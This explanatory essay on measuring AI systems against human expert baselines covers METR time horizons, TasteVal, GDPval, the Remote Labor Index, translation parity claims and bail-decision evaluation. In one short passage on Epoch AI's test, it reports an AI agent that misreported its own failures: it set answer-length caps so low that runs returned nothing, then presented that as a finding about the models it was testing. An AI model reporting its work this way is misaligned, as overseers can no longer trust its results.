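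But on one of the six, the Virology Capabilities Test, the experts had to pick every correct option, while the model had to pick only one. This mismatch, which Reed and colleagues note, makes the experts look worse. A different model, OpenAI's o3, scored 59% on the easier form and 44% on the harder one, which suggests how large the effect could be, though the two sets of questions differed slightly.

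The evaluator's corrections can also affect the baseline. Liu and colleagues fixed simple syntax errors in the experts' code before scoring it and left out the two incomplete submissions. Both decisions probably raised the human score, which makes the agents' win more convincing. Graders of written work should also not know whether a person or an AI system produced it, as "Comparing AI work with expert work when there is no single right answer" explains.

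A single score can also hide an important difference between experts and models. In *SciPredict*, their overall accuracy was similar: experts got about 20% of the predictions right and the models between 14% and 26%. Sehwag and colleagues also asked both to rate how predictable each result was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on results they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20% whatever rating they gave. The experts' ratings would therefore be much more useful to a laboratory deciding which experiments to skip.

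### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's best-known measure uses people to find out how hard a task is, and does not compare scores at all. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which for two attempts is the square root of the two times multiplied together. METR then fits a curve to each AI system's results:

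chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the system's *50% time horizon*. A horizon of four hours means that the system should succeed about half the time on tasks that take people four hours. The system itself usually finishes much faster.

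METR leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes people. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 8 hours, and a third gives up after 16. The geometric mean of the two successes is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. Counting the third attempt as 16 hours raises the mean to 6.3 hours, and that person would have needed even longer to finish. Leaving out the failed attempt therefore makes the task seem easier than it is and gives an AI system too little credit for solving it.

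According to a January 2026 note by one of the method's main authors, METR made this choice because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, although counting failures would increase the estimated task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that counting them raises AI time horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than the figure for any one model.

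Other choices make tasks look longer, and so make the AI systems look more capable. METR's baseliners are new to each task, and METR thinks their times probably overestimate how long an expert would need. The best engineers would also be faster than METR's contractors.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

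The method is weakest on the longest tasks, because few people have done them. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. METR later warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the difficulty scale is still based on how long tasks take humans.

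### TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) were careful about most of these steps in *TasteVal*, which compared AI models with experts at choosing machine-learning experiments and learning from the results. They wrote eight new tasks in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and they keep the tasks private so that models can't learn the answers in training.

The test is meant to measure research judgement rather than coding skill, so neither the experts nor the models write code. They describe an experiment in words, and a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 carries it out and reports the result. The agent isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model. Every attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and must finish within 120 hours.

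Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task. Before starting, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review, knowing only roughly what the problem would be. Experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best attempt on each task became the expert baseline.

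The main measure is the *compute multiplier*:

multiplier = computing time the expert baseline needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach the same score.

Two attempts rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the weaker one's final score. The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's. If the best expert takes all 40 hours to reach a final score that the model passes after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2x. If the model takes all 40 hours to reach a score the expert reached after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25x. Jaffe and Sherburn combine results across tasks with a geometric mean, so 2x on one task and 0.5x on another average to 1x.

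Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier at 2.3x, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.7x and 1.6x, but their intervals include 1x, so the study doesn't show that they beat the experts. Once a model passes the experts' best score, comparing it with them shows only how quickly it reached that score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore measured recent models against Claude Opus 5.0 and converted the result into expert units, which makes the 2.3x estimate partly indirect.

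Opus 5.5's advantage was mostly speed. Its final results were only 1.14 times as good as the expert baseline, measured from a deliberately weak starting solution. Each of its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The experts may have been at a slight disadvantage because the system was unfamiliar to them. An automatic check rejected 5.6 of their experiment descriptions per attempt, usually for being too vague, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. The experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing, which suggests that they were still learning how to write the descriptions. But rejections used no computing time, and Jaffe and Sherburn don't consider them clear evidence that the baseline is too low.

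In a further test on four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0, and its multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x. The experts in the baseline had received scores as they worked and might also have done worse without them, so 0.54x is a lower bound on how the model would compare with the experts under equal conditions.

### Why the best of several experts is a moving target

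Taking the best attempt sets a high standard, but the standard depends on how many people the evaluator recruits. Suppose experts' scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The better of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average gap between two random scores is 2/√π, or about 1.13 standard deviations, so the expected best of two is about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. With more experts it keeps rising:

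| Experts | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

If expert scores follow a bell curve, an AI system that scores one standard deviation above the average expert would beat the typical best of three experts but lose to the typical best of five. A company could honestly report either result. Whatever the shape of the distribution, a system as good as a randomly chosen expert has a one in three chance of beating the best of two experts and a one in eleven chance of beating the best of ten.

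TasteVal had an average of three experts per task. With ten, the baseline would almost certainly be higher and Opus 5.5's multiplier lower, though nobody can say by how much. The best human attempt is also partly due to luck, and a lucky attempt is more likely when there are more attempts. However, Jaffe and Sherburn compared the best human attempt at each task with the average of the model's six attempts, which is a demanding test for the model. An evaluator who uses the best of several experts should also report how many took part and their average result.

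### Uncertainty over people and tasks

A margin of error should allow for the choice of experts as well as the choice of tasks.

TasteVal's interval covers only part of this uncertainty. Jaffe and Sherburn used a *bootstrap*. They drew eight tasks at random from the eight, so that some could appear more than once and others not at all, and did the same with the model's attempts. They repeated this 1,000 times, recalculating the multiplier each time, and took the range containing the middle 95% of results. They kept the best human attempts fixed, so the interval of 1.15 to 4.37 shows how much the result might change with other tasks and other runs of the model, but not with other experts. The full uncertainty is wider, and the lower end is already close to 1x, so the claim that Opus 5.5 beats experts of this kind is less secure than the interval suggests.

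Redrawing the experts in the same way would help only a little, because with two or three people per task, redrawing cannot produce someone better than the best person who took part. The evaluator needs to recruit more people.

METR's intervals have a similar gap. According to METR's March 2026 analysis of its modelling assumptions, they come from resampling groups of related tasks, individual tasks and AI attempts, while the human times stay fixed. ErnestScribbler added the uncertainty in those times and found that the intervals widened by only 14%, because random errors largely cancel out over many tasks. But if METR's baseliners were all slower than typical experts, by about as much as one person usually differs from another, the errors wouldn't cancel, and every time horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A statistical interval can't reveal that kind of error, so readers need to know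 who the baseliners were and how they worked.

### What a report should disclose

STREAM's criteria for human baselines would suit almost any field.

| | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | How many took part, and their qualifications | How the evaluator recruited them, including any likely bias |
| **Results** | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and any differences from the AI system's test |
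| **Conditions** | Time allowed and resources available | How the evaluator motivated people, and how long they actually spent |
| **If there is no baseline** | The reason, and another point of comparison | Supporting details, and the main uncertainties in the comparison |

If the experts in a safety test's baseline are poorly motivated, the model will seem more dangerous than it is. When a human baseline would be too expensive, illegal or uninformative, McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts in advance what score would be worrying. Comparing a new model only with other recent models is riskier, because each may seem only slightly more capable than the last while the overall level becomes dangerous.

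Most published baselines fall well short of these criteria. Kang and colleagues audited 101 reports that introduced benchmarks for questions about images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and 28 of those didn't state how many people took part. One report gave a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the original studies may have been careful, but readers have no way to check.

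## Comparing AI work with expert work when there is no single right answer

A legal memo, a sales presentation or a translated article can be good in many ways, so no answer key could list every acceptable version. Instead, evaluators usually ask an expert to compare a person's work with an AI system's. The person's work serves as the human baseline, and the expert's preference replaces the answer key.

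### How a blind comparison works

The evaluator writes a brief, which is a request plus any files it depends on, and gives it to both a professional and the AI system. The evaluator removes names and other labels from the two pieces of work and puts them in random order, because graders can favor whichever piece they see first. A grader from the same field reads the brief, examines both pieces, and picks the better one or calls a tie. Ideally the grader also writes down a reason, so the evaluator can check what the choice depended on. The evaluator repeats this with many briefs and several graders.

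Removing the labels doesn't always hide which work came from an AI system. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work, that graders could sometimes have recognized the models by their style. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An evaluator can ask graders afterwards to guess which piece was the AI's. If they are usually right, their opinion of AI may have affected their choices.

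A comparison also only ranks the two pieces. The winner may be unusable, and the loser may be perfectly good.

### Ties and the 50% line

The *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the grader prefers the AI system's work. *Wins plus ties* also counts the comparisons in which the grader sees no difference. If a system wins 38 of 100 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 42, its win rate is 38% and its wins plus ties rate is 58%.

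| Measure | AI system | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| **Wins only** | 38% | 42% |
| **Wins plus ties** | 58% | 62% |
| **Each tie as half a win** | 48% | 52% |
| **Ties left out** | 47.5% | 52.5% |

The expert is ahead on every measure. But the developer could truthfully announce that the system "matched or beat experts in 58% of comparisons", which sounds like a victory because 58% is more than half. When ties are counted with wins, two equal competitors each score 50% plus half the tie rate, so a score of 60% would indicate equality here.

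Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, still prefer wins plus ties, because some tasks may leave little room to improve on the expert's work. If a customer needs a price quote and the expert's is correct, an AI system can hardly do better than tie. This is a reasonable argument for counting ties, but it doesn't justify a 50% threshold. If evaluators report wins, ties and losses separately, readers can calculate any of the four measures.

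### When a draw is evidence of equality

GDPval's graders compare work on 220 tasks. If a system is exactly as good as the experts and each task counts as one win or loss, the standard error of its win rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 220) ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the result will be within 6.6 points of 50%. Having several graders compare each task reduces the noise from individual graders, but it doesn't add tasks. GDPval collects nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 in total. If these were all independent, the standard error would be only 1.1 points, so the true figure is somewhere between 1.1 and 3.4.

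A claim of parity often rests on a test that found "no significant difference" between the system and people. That result can mean the test was too small to detect a difference. If a system wins 6 of 20 comparisons, the result is not statistically significant by the usual standard, because a fair coin would give a result at least that uneven about 12% of the time. But the 95% interval for the system's true win rate runs from 12% to 54%, so the system may well be much worse than the experts.

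To show equality, an evaluator has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. Suppose the margin is 5 points, so a true score between 45% and 55% counts as parity. The whole confidence interval then has to fit inside that range. With 220 tasks and a standard error of 3.4 points, the interval is too wide even if the result is exactly 50%, because it runs from 43.4% to 56.6%. The evaluator would need at least 385 tasks, and more if the result was slightly off 50%. An employer who only wants to know that the system is not noticeably worse only needs to check that the lower end of the interval is above 45%.

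### Machine translation's claim of human parity

Machine translation shows what can go wrong with a parity claim. In 2018 a Microsoft team, Hassan, Aue and colleagues, announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system had matched human translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of the two sets of translations. Bilingual crowd workers rated the translations one sentence at a time and scored the system's about as high as professional ones.

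Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) repeated the comparison in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, using the same system's output but with professional translators as raters. Some raters compared human and machine versions of single sentences, and others compared whole documents, judging either accuracy or fluency.

| | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy, single sentences** | 50% | 9% | 41% |
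| **Accuracy, whole documents** | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| **Fluency, single sentences** | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| **Fluency, whole documents** | 22% | 29% | 50% |

On accuracy, the machine's lead was not statistically significant when raters judged single sentences, but the human lead was significant when they judged whole documents. This is probably because some mistakes only show up across sentences. If a system translates a company's name in two different ways, each sentence can look fine by itself. Collecting more ratings of single sentences would not have revealed such mistakes.

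The last row also shows that adding ties to wins can be misleading. Raters preferred the human documents more than twice as often as the machine's, yet the machine's wins and ties total about 51%.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) identified another problem. About half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler, so it is easier to translate back. On the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were clearly better than the machine translations. Professional translators also distinguished human from machine work more sharply than non-experts did.

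Neither study found a mistake in Microsoft's statistics. The claim held when crowd workers judged single sentences, half of them unusually easy, but not when professionals judged translated news articles, which is what most readers would have taken "human parity" to mean.

Researchers have since changed how they test translation. For the 2025 round of the field's main annual contest, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues chose texts for their difficulty, supplied them as whole documents and had professional annotators judge the results. The judging method can still decide the outcome. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2025) compared published literary translations with the output of language models. When raters marked and weighted individual errors, nearly 60% of the human translations scored no better than the machine versions. When raters instead chose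 the best and worst versions, they picked the human translation 80% to 100% of the time. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the published translations were consistently better and that the models translated too literally. The models of late 2026 are newer than any tested in these studies, so a claim that they match professional translators would need a new test under the same demanding conditions.

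### GDPval

GDPval applies blind comparison to a much wider range of work. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each, they took the highest-earning occupations done mostly on a computer, 44 in all, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and mechanical engineers. Professionals in those occupations, with at least four years' experience and an average of 14, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task went through about five human reviews.

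In one task, a concierge at a golf club in Hawaii has to turn rough notes and screenshots into a guide to handling reservations. The work takes a professional about seven hours on average. The published results come from the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public, five per occupation. Each model attempts each task three times, and three graders compare each attempt with the expert's version. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

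The graders still often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues score a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and define the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. For example, if one grader prefers the model's work and the other calls a tie, their agreement is 0.5. Average agreement was 71%. Two graders choosing at random would average at least 50%, so the real graders were at most about 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. "Why experts disagree, and how their disagreement limits a score" discusses the reasons. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, but it did worse on the output of OpenAI's more capable models, possibly because AI models tend to favor their own work.

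Claude Opus 4.1 did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 did best on plain text. GPT-5 was particularly good at following instructions and calculating correctly, but more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its files more carefully, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 points. Some of that gain may have come from better content, because the new instructions also covered correctness.

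In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best among the models, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with experts. The experts won the other 52.4%, so they were ahead even if ties count as wins for the model. Patwardhan and colleagues write that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which is hard to reconcile with 47.6%.

Scores then rose quickly. In their 2026 poster on *GDPval* at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues report roughly 74% wins plus ties for the best model. According to Brand and Burnham of the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. The standard GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting had 50% wins and 21% ties. Epoch AI's GDPval page shows win rates without ties by default, so a reader might see GPT-5.2 at 50% there and at 71% elsewhere.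 Either way, it was well ahead of the experts, losing only 29% of the comparisons.

The most recent scores against experts are in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026). GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of the time, compared with 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper doesn't separate wins from ties, but however ties are counted, GPT-5.5 lost only 15.1% of the time. The more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, but with 220 tasks, the gap between it and GPT-5.5 could easily be chance.

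Brand and Burnham explain that the similarly named GDPval-AA compares models with one another and does not include the experts' work, so its ratings can't show whether a model is better or worse than a professional. In September 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA v2, which uses Elo ratings, the system for ranking chess players. With that gap, Astra would be expected to score about 44% against Sol.

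A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review cases that GPT-5 had lost. The experts rated GPT-5's work as acceptable but weaker than the original expert's in about half of these cases, and as unfit for use in 29%, including roughly 3% where it would have been harmful or dangerously wrong. In the remaining 23%, they preferred GPT-5's version.

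Checking the work also takes time. Suppose a professional asks GPT-5 for a draft, spends 109 minutes reviewing it, and does the whole job from scratch if the draft isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that 39% of the drafts are good enough and that the job takes 404 minutes by hand. The expected time is 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 355 minutes, plus a few minutes for the model to run. GPT-5 produced a draft 90 times faster than an expert, but using it reduces the professional's expected time by only about 11%.

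### The Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's employee standard

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients. The projects include animations, architectural drawings, product designs and music, and took the freelancers 29 hours on average. Human judges compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would consider it at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

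When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic announced 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and roughly 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Part of that rise may come from better test conditions. At first, agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By the time the Center for AI Safety tested Fable 5, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticize their drafts. But more time and software weren't enough by themselves. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after the organizers had extended the time limit and installed more software.

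Epoch AI used a different standard and tested whether AI systems could do its own staff's work. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee would have. It got one attempt, with no human help.

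Epoch scored the results with a rubric based on what it expects from employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. In one experiment, Astra capped the length of answers so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. That mistake presumably made some of the requirements it met on that task worth little.

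Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard. Epoch removes tasks once AI can do them. For example, Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The test therefore measures the work still left for people, so a model's average score understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

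### How all three results can be true

The three tests seem to place AI systems above professionals, somewhat below them, and not yet good enough to hire.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | Office work, written up by professionals for the test | Completed freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | Epoch AI's own work |
| **Information** | Everything needed is in the brief or online | Everything needed is in the brief | The system has to gather some of it |
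| **Standard** | One expert's work, judged by others in the occupation | One freelancer's work, judged as a client would | A rubric of what Epoch AI expects from staff |
| **To pass** | Win or tie | Win or tie | Meet every requirement |
| **Best result** | 84.9% (April 2026) | 41.3% (November 2026) | No model passed (November 2026) |

The dates explain some of the gap between the first two columns, but not most of it, since the same model, GPT-5.5, scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The pass mark was essentially the same, so the difference must come mainly from the tasks, the judges or the tools.

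The results most likely differ because the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. A GDPval task usually ends in a document or spreadsheet, which a language model can produce by writing text and code. A typical Remote Labor Index project requires the model to operate design software and notice what looks or sounds wrong. The greater length of Remote Labor Index projects seems a less likely explanation. GDPval win rates fall as tasks get longer, but on the Remote Labor Index the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a project had taken the freelancer.

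The gap between GDPval and Epoch's test probably has more to do with the instructions and the pass mark. GDPval briefs are unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving the model to work out where to find data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse. Epoch's tasks already require the model to work these things out.

A rule that work must meet every requirement is also hard to satisfy. If a task has ten requirements and a system has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only about 35% of the time. The same system could still win most pairwise comparisons with an expert, because the expert's work has faults too. A rubric lists what an employer wants, which staff may not always achieve themselves.

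An employer deciding whether to use AI for a first draft could therefore learn a good deal from GDPval. Before letting a system work unsupervised, the employer would need a test closer to Epoch's, run on the employer's own tasks.

### Do graders reward length and polish?

Critics of pairwise comparison often object that graders prefer work that looks impressive. Long answers seem thorough, and a confident tone can hide mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* that people noticed fewer factual errors in text written more assertively. Brand and Burnham raise the same concern about GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, because little is known about how the organizers get graders to judge as a paying customer would.

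AI judges are similarly swayed by the length of an answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, using a benchmark in which an AI judge compares chatbot answers. They told the same model to be either concise or wordy, and its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. They then used a statistical model of how the difference in length affects the judge's choice to estimate the win rate if both answers had been equally long. The range narrowed to 41.9–51.6%. The public ranking site Chatbot Arena makes a similar adjustment to human votes, for headings, lists and bold type as well as length.

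Corrections for length and polish can go too far. An answer may be longer because it covers a risk the other missed, and correcting for length removes some of the credit for that. Polish is part of the job in some GDPval tasks, since a client would be right to reject slides with text running off the page.

More direct controls avoid that problem. An evaluator can set the same length limit for both sides and, where appearance doesn't matter, convert both pieces to the same format. Graders can check for serious errors before choosing the better piece, and mark accuracy separately from presentation. The evaluator can also plant a mistake in a few well-presented pieces and count how many graders find it. If most graders miss it, the win rates mainly reflect appearance.

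The explanations GDPval's graders gave for their choices suggest that they looked beyond appearance. They most often preferred the expert's work because the model had not fully followed the instructions. GPT-5 made fewer such mistakes and lost mainly on formatting. But graders ranked Claude Opus 4.1 above GPT-5 overall, even though GPT-5 was more accurate. A client who cared only about correct figures might have ranked GPT-5 higher.

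Sometimes a grader has to open the file to find the problem. For a Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 had to draw a floor plan and produce realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Its picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model underneath was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to catch such problems and calibrated it on older models, and its pass rate for them was about right. For the newer GPT-5.5, the judge reported a pass rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human judges. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 18.8% and 8.33%. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it could help track progress between rounds of human grading. But it couldn't reliably operate the design software, so it tended to accept work that a client would have sent back.

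## The different ways a correct answer can be missing

Many decisions are never checked against a correct answer, and what an evaluator can do instead depends on why. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a framework for deciding whether an AI system should replace an existing process, describes four situations in which the ground truth is missing: it can be unknowable, delayed, expensive or withheld. Other questions have several acceptable answers. On a *contested question*, competent and informed people still differ after correcting any obvious errors, often because they agree about the facts but not about what matters.

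| | Example | What would supply the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Unknowable** | Whether a defendant held in jail would have fled if released | Nothing for that defendant, though similar people's outcomes allow an estimate |
| **Delayed** | Whether a newly approved supplier will commit fraud | Waiting |
| **Expensive** | Whether a mammogram shows cancer | A biopsy and years of follow-up |
| **Withheld** | How often an organization's own reviewers make mistakes | A decision to keep records, or to release them |
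| **Several acceptable answers** | How to write a program that analyzes videos of flies | A test that every valid solution passes |
| **Contested** | How high a risk of flight justifies jail | A choice about values, by whoever has the right to make it |

### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju et al., 2017) compared New York City's judges with an algorithm that predicted who would fail to appear in court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under state law. The judges had released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those missed a court date. Nobody knows how many of the other 26.4% would have missed one, because they were not released. This is the *selective labels problem*, in which the decisions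 being evaluated also determine which outcomes can be observed.

The missing outcomes can make an algorithm look better than it is. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a gang tattoo that judges can see but that doesn't appear in the data. Suppose 20 of 100 young defendants have the tattoo. The judges detain those 20 and release the other 80, of whom 8 miss court. Because the 20 were detained, the data can't show whether they would have missed court. An evaluator who knows only the defendants' ages would assume that they had the same 10% risk as the defendants who were released, and would expect 10 missed court dates if an algorithm released all 100. If 15 of the 20 would have missed court, the true number is 23.

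Kleinberg and colleagues began with defendants whom judges released but the algorithm would have jailed, because records show what those defendants did after release and nothing has to be guessed. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

That might only mean that judges are reluctant to jail people. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with stricter ones. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so the judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. By choosing whom else to jail from among the people the lenient judges released, the algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 2.8 points more, or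 a 20.1% reduction by jailing 6.6 points more. The stricter judges were evidently jailing many low-risk people while releasing riskier ones.

If the algorithm made every decision, it would also release some people whom the judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate their outcomes from those of similar defendants who went free, so the tattoo problem applies again. By these estimates, the algorithm could cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4% without more missed dates. Under the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges detained would have fled, the gains shrank to roughly 14% fewer missed dates or 19% fewer people in jail. These simulations assume that judges follow the algorithm completely, but hidden information alone seems unlikely to explain the result.

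A randomized trial can avoid filling in outcomes at all. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. Suppose such a trial had 1,000 cases in each group:

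| | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Released, behaved well** | 560 | 570 |
| **Released, misbehaved** | 140 | 110 |
| **Cash bail, behavior if released unknown** | 300 | 320 |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same number who would behave well if released. The second group has 10 more such people among those released, so it must have 10 fewer among those given cash bail. We can therefore calculate that the judge with the recommendation makes 10 fewer unnecessary demands for bail and 30 fewer mistaken releases, or 40 fewer errors in total, without knowing how many errors either group contains.

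In the trial, the recommendations made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. Ben-Michael and colleagues could give only a range for how accurate the algorithm would be on its own, because the algorithm never released anyone. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the uncertainty comes from cases that the person refused and the AI system would have approved, such as a rejected loan application. In Dane County, the unaided judge demanded cash bail in 9.4% of the cases where the algorithm would not have. Depending on how the people in that 9.4% would have behaved without cash bail, the algorithm could be up to 9.4 points more or less accurate than the judge across all the cases where it would not have demanded bail.

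Even with that uncertainty, the data showed that the algorithm alone would impose cash bail unnecessarily much more often than the judge. This doesn't contradict the New York result, because the Wisconsin algorithm was a simple formula with a fixed rule for turning scores into recommendations, and it tended to be harsher than the judge. A finding about one algorithm and court may not apply to another.

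### Scoring forecasts

If the answer is merely delayed, an evaluator can record predictions now and score them later. The usual measure for yes-or-no events is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores

(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens, and

(0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

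Lower is better. The evaluator averages the score over many questions, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% makes the expected score 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen about as often as predicted, so that those given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Another forecaster, who says 10% on two-thirds of days and 70% on the rest, is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.13, because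 these forecasts distinguish days when rain is likely from days when it isn't.

The score also depends on the questions. If only 5% of the events happen, someone who forecasts 5% every time scores under 0.05 without knowing anything about the individual events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models with each other on the same questions and with the base rate, the share of such events that happen.

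### AI systems and superforecasters

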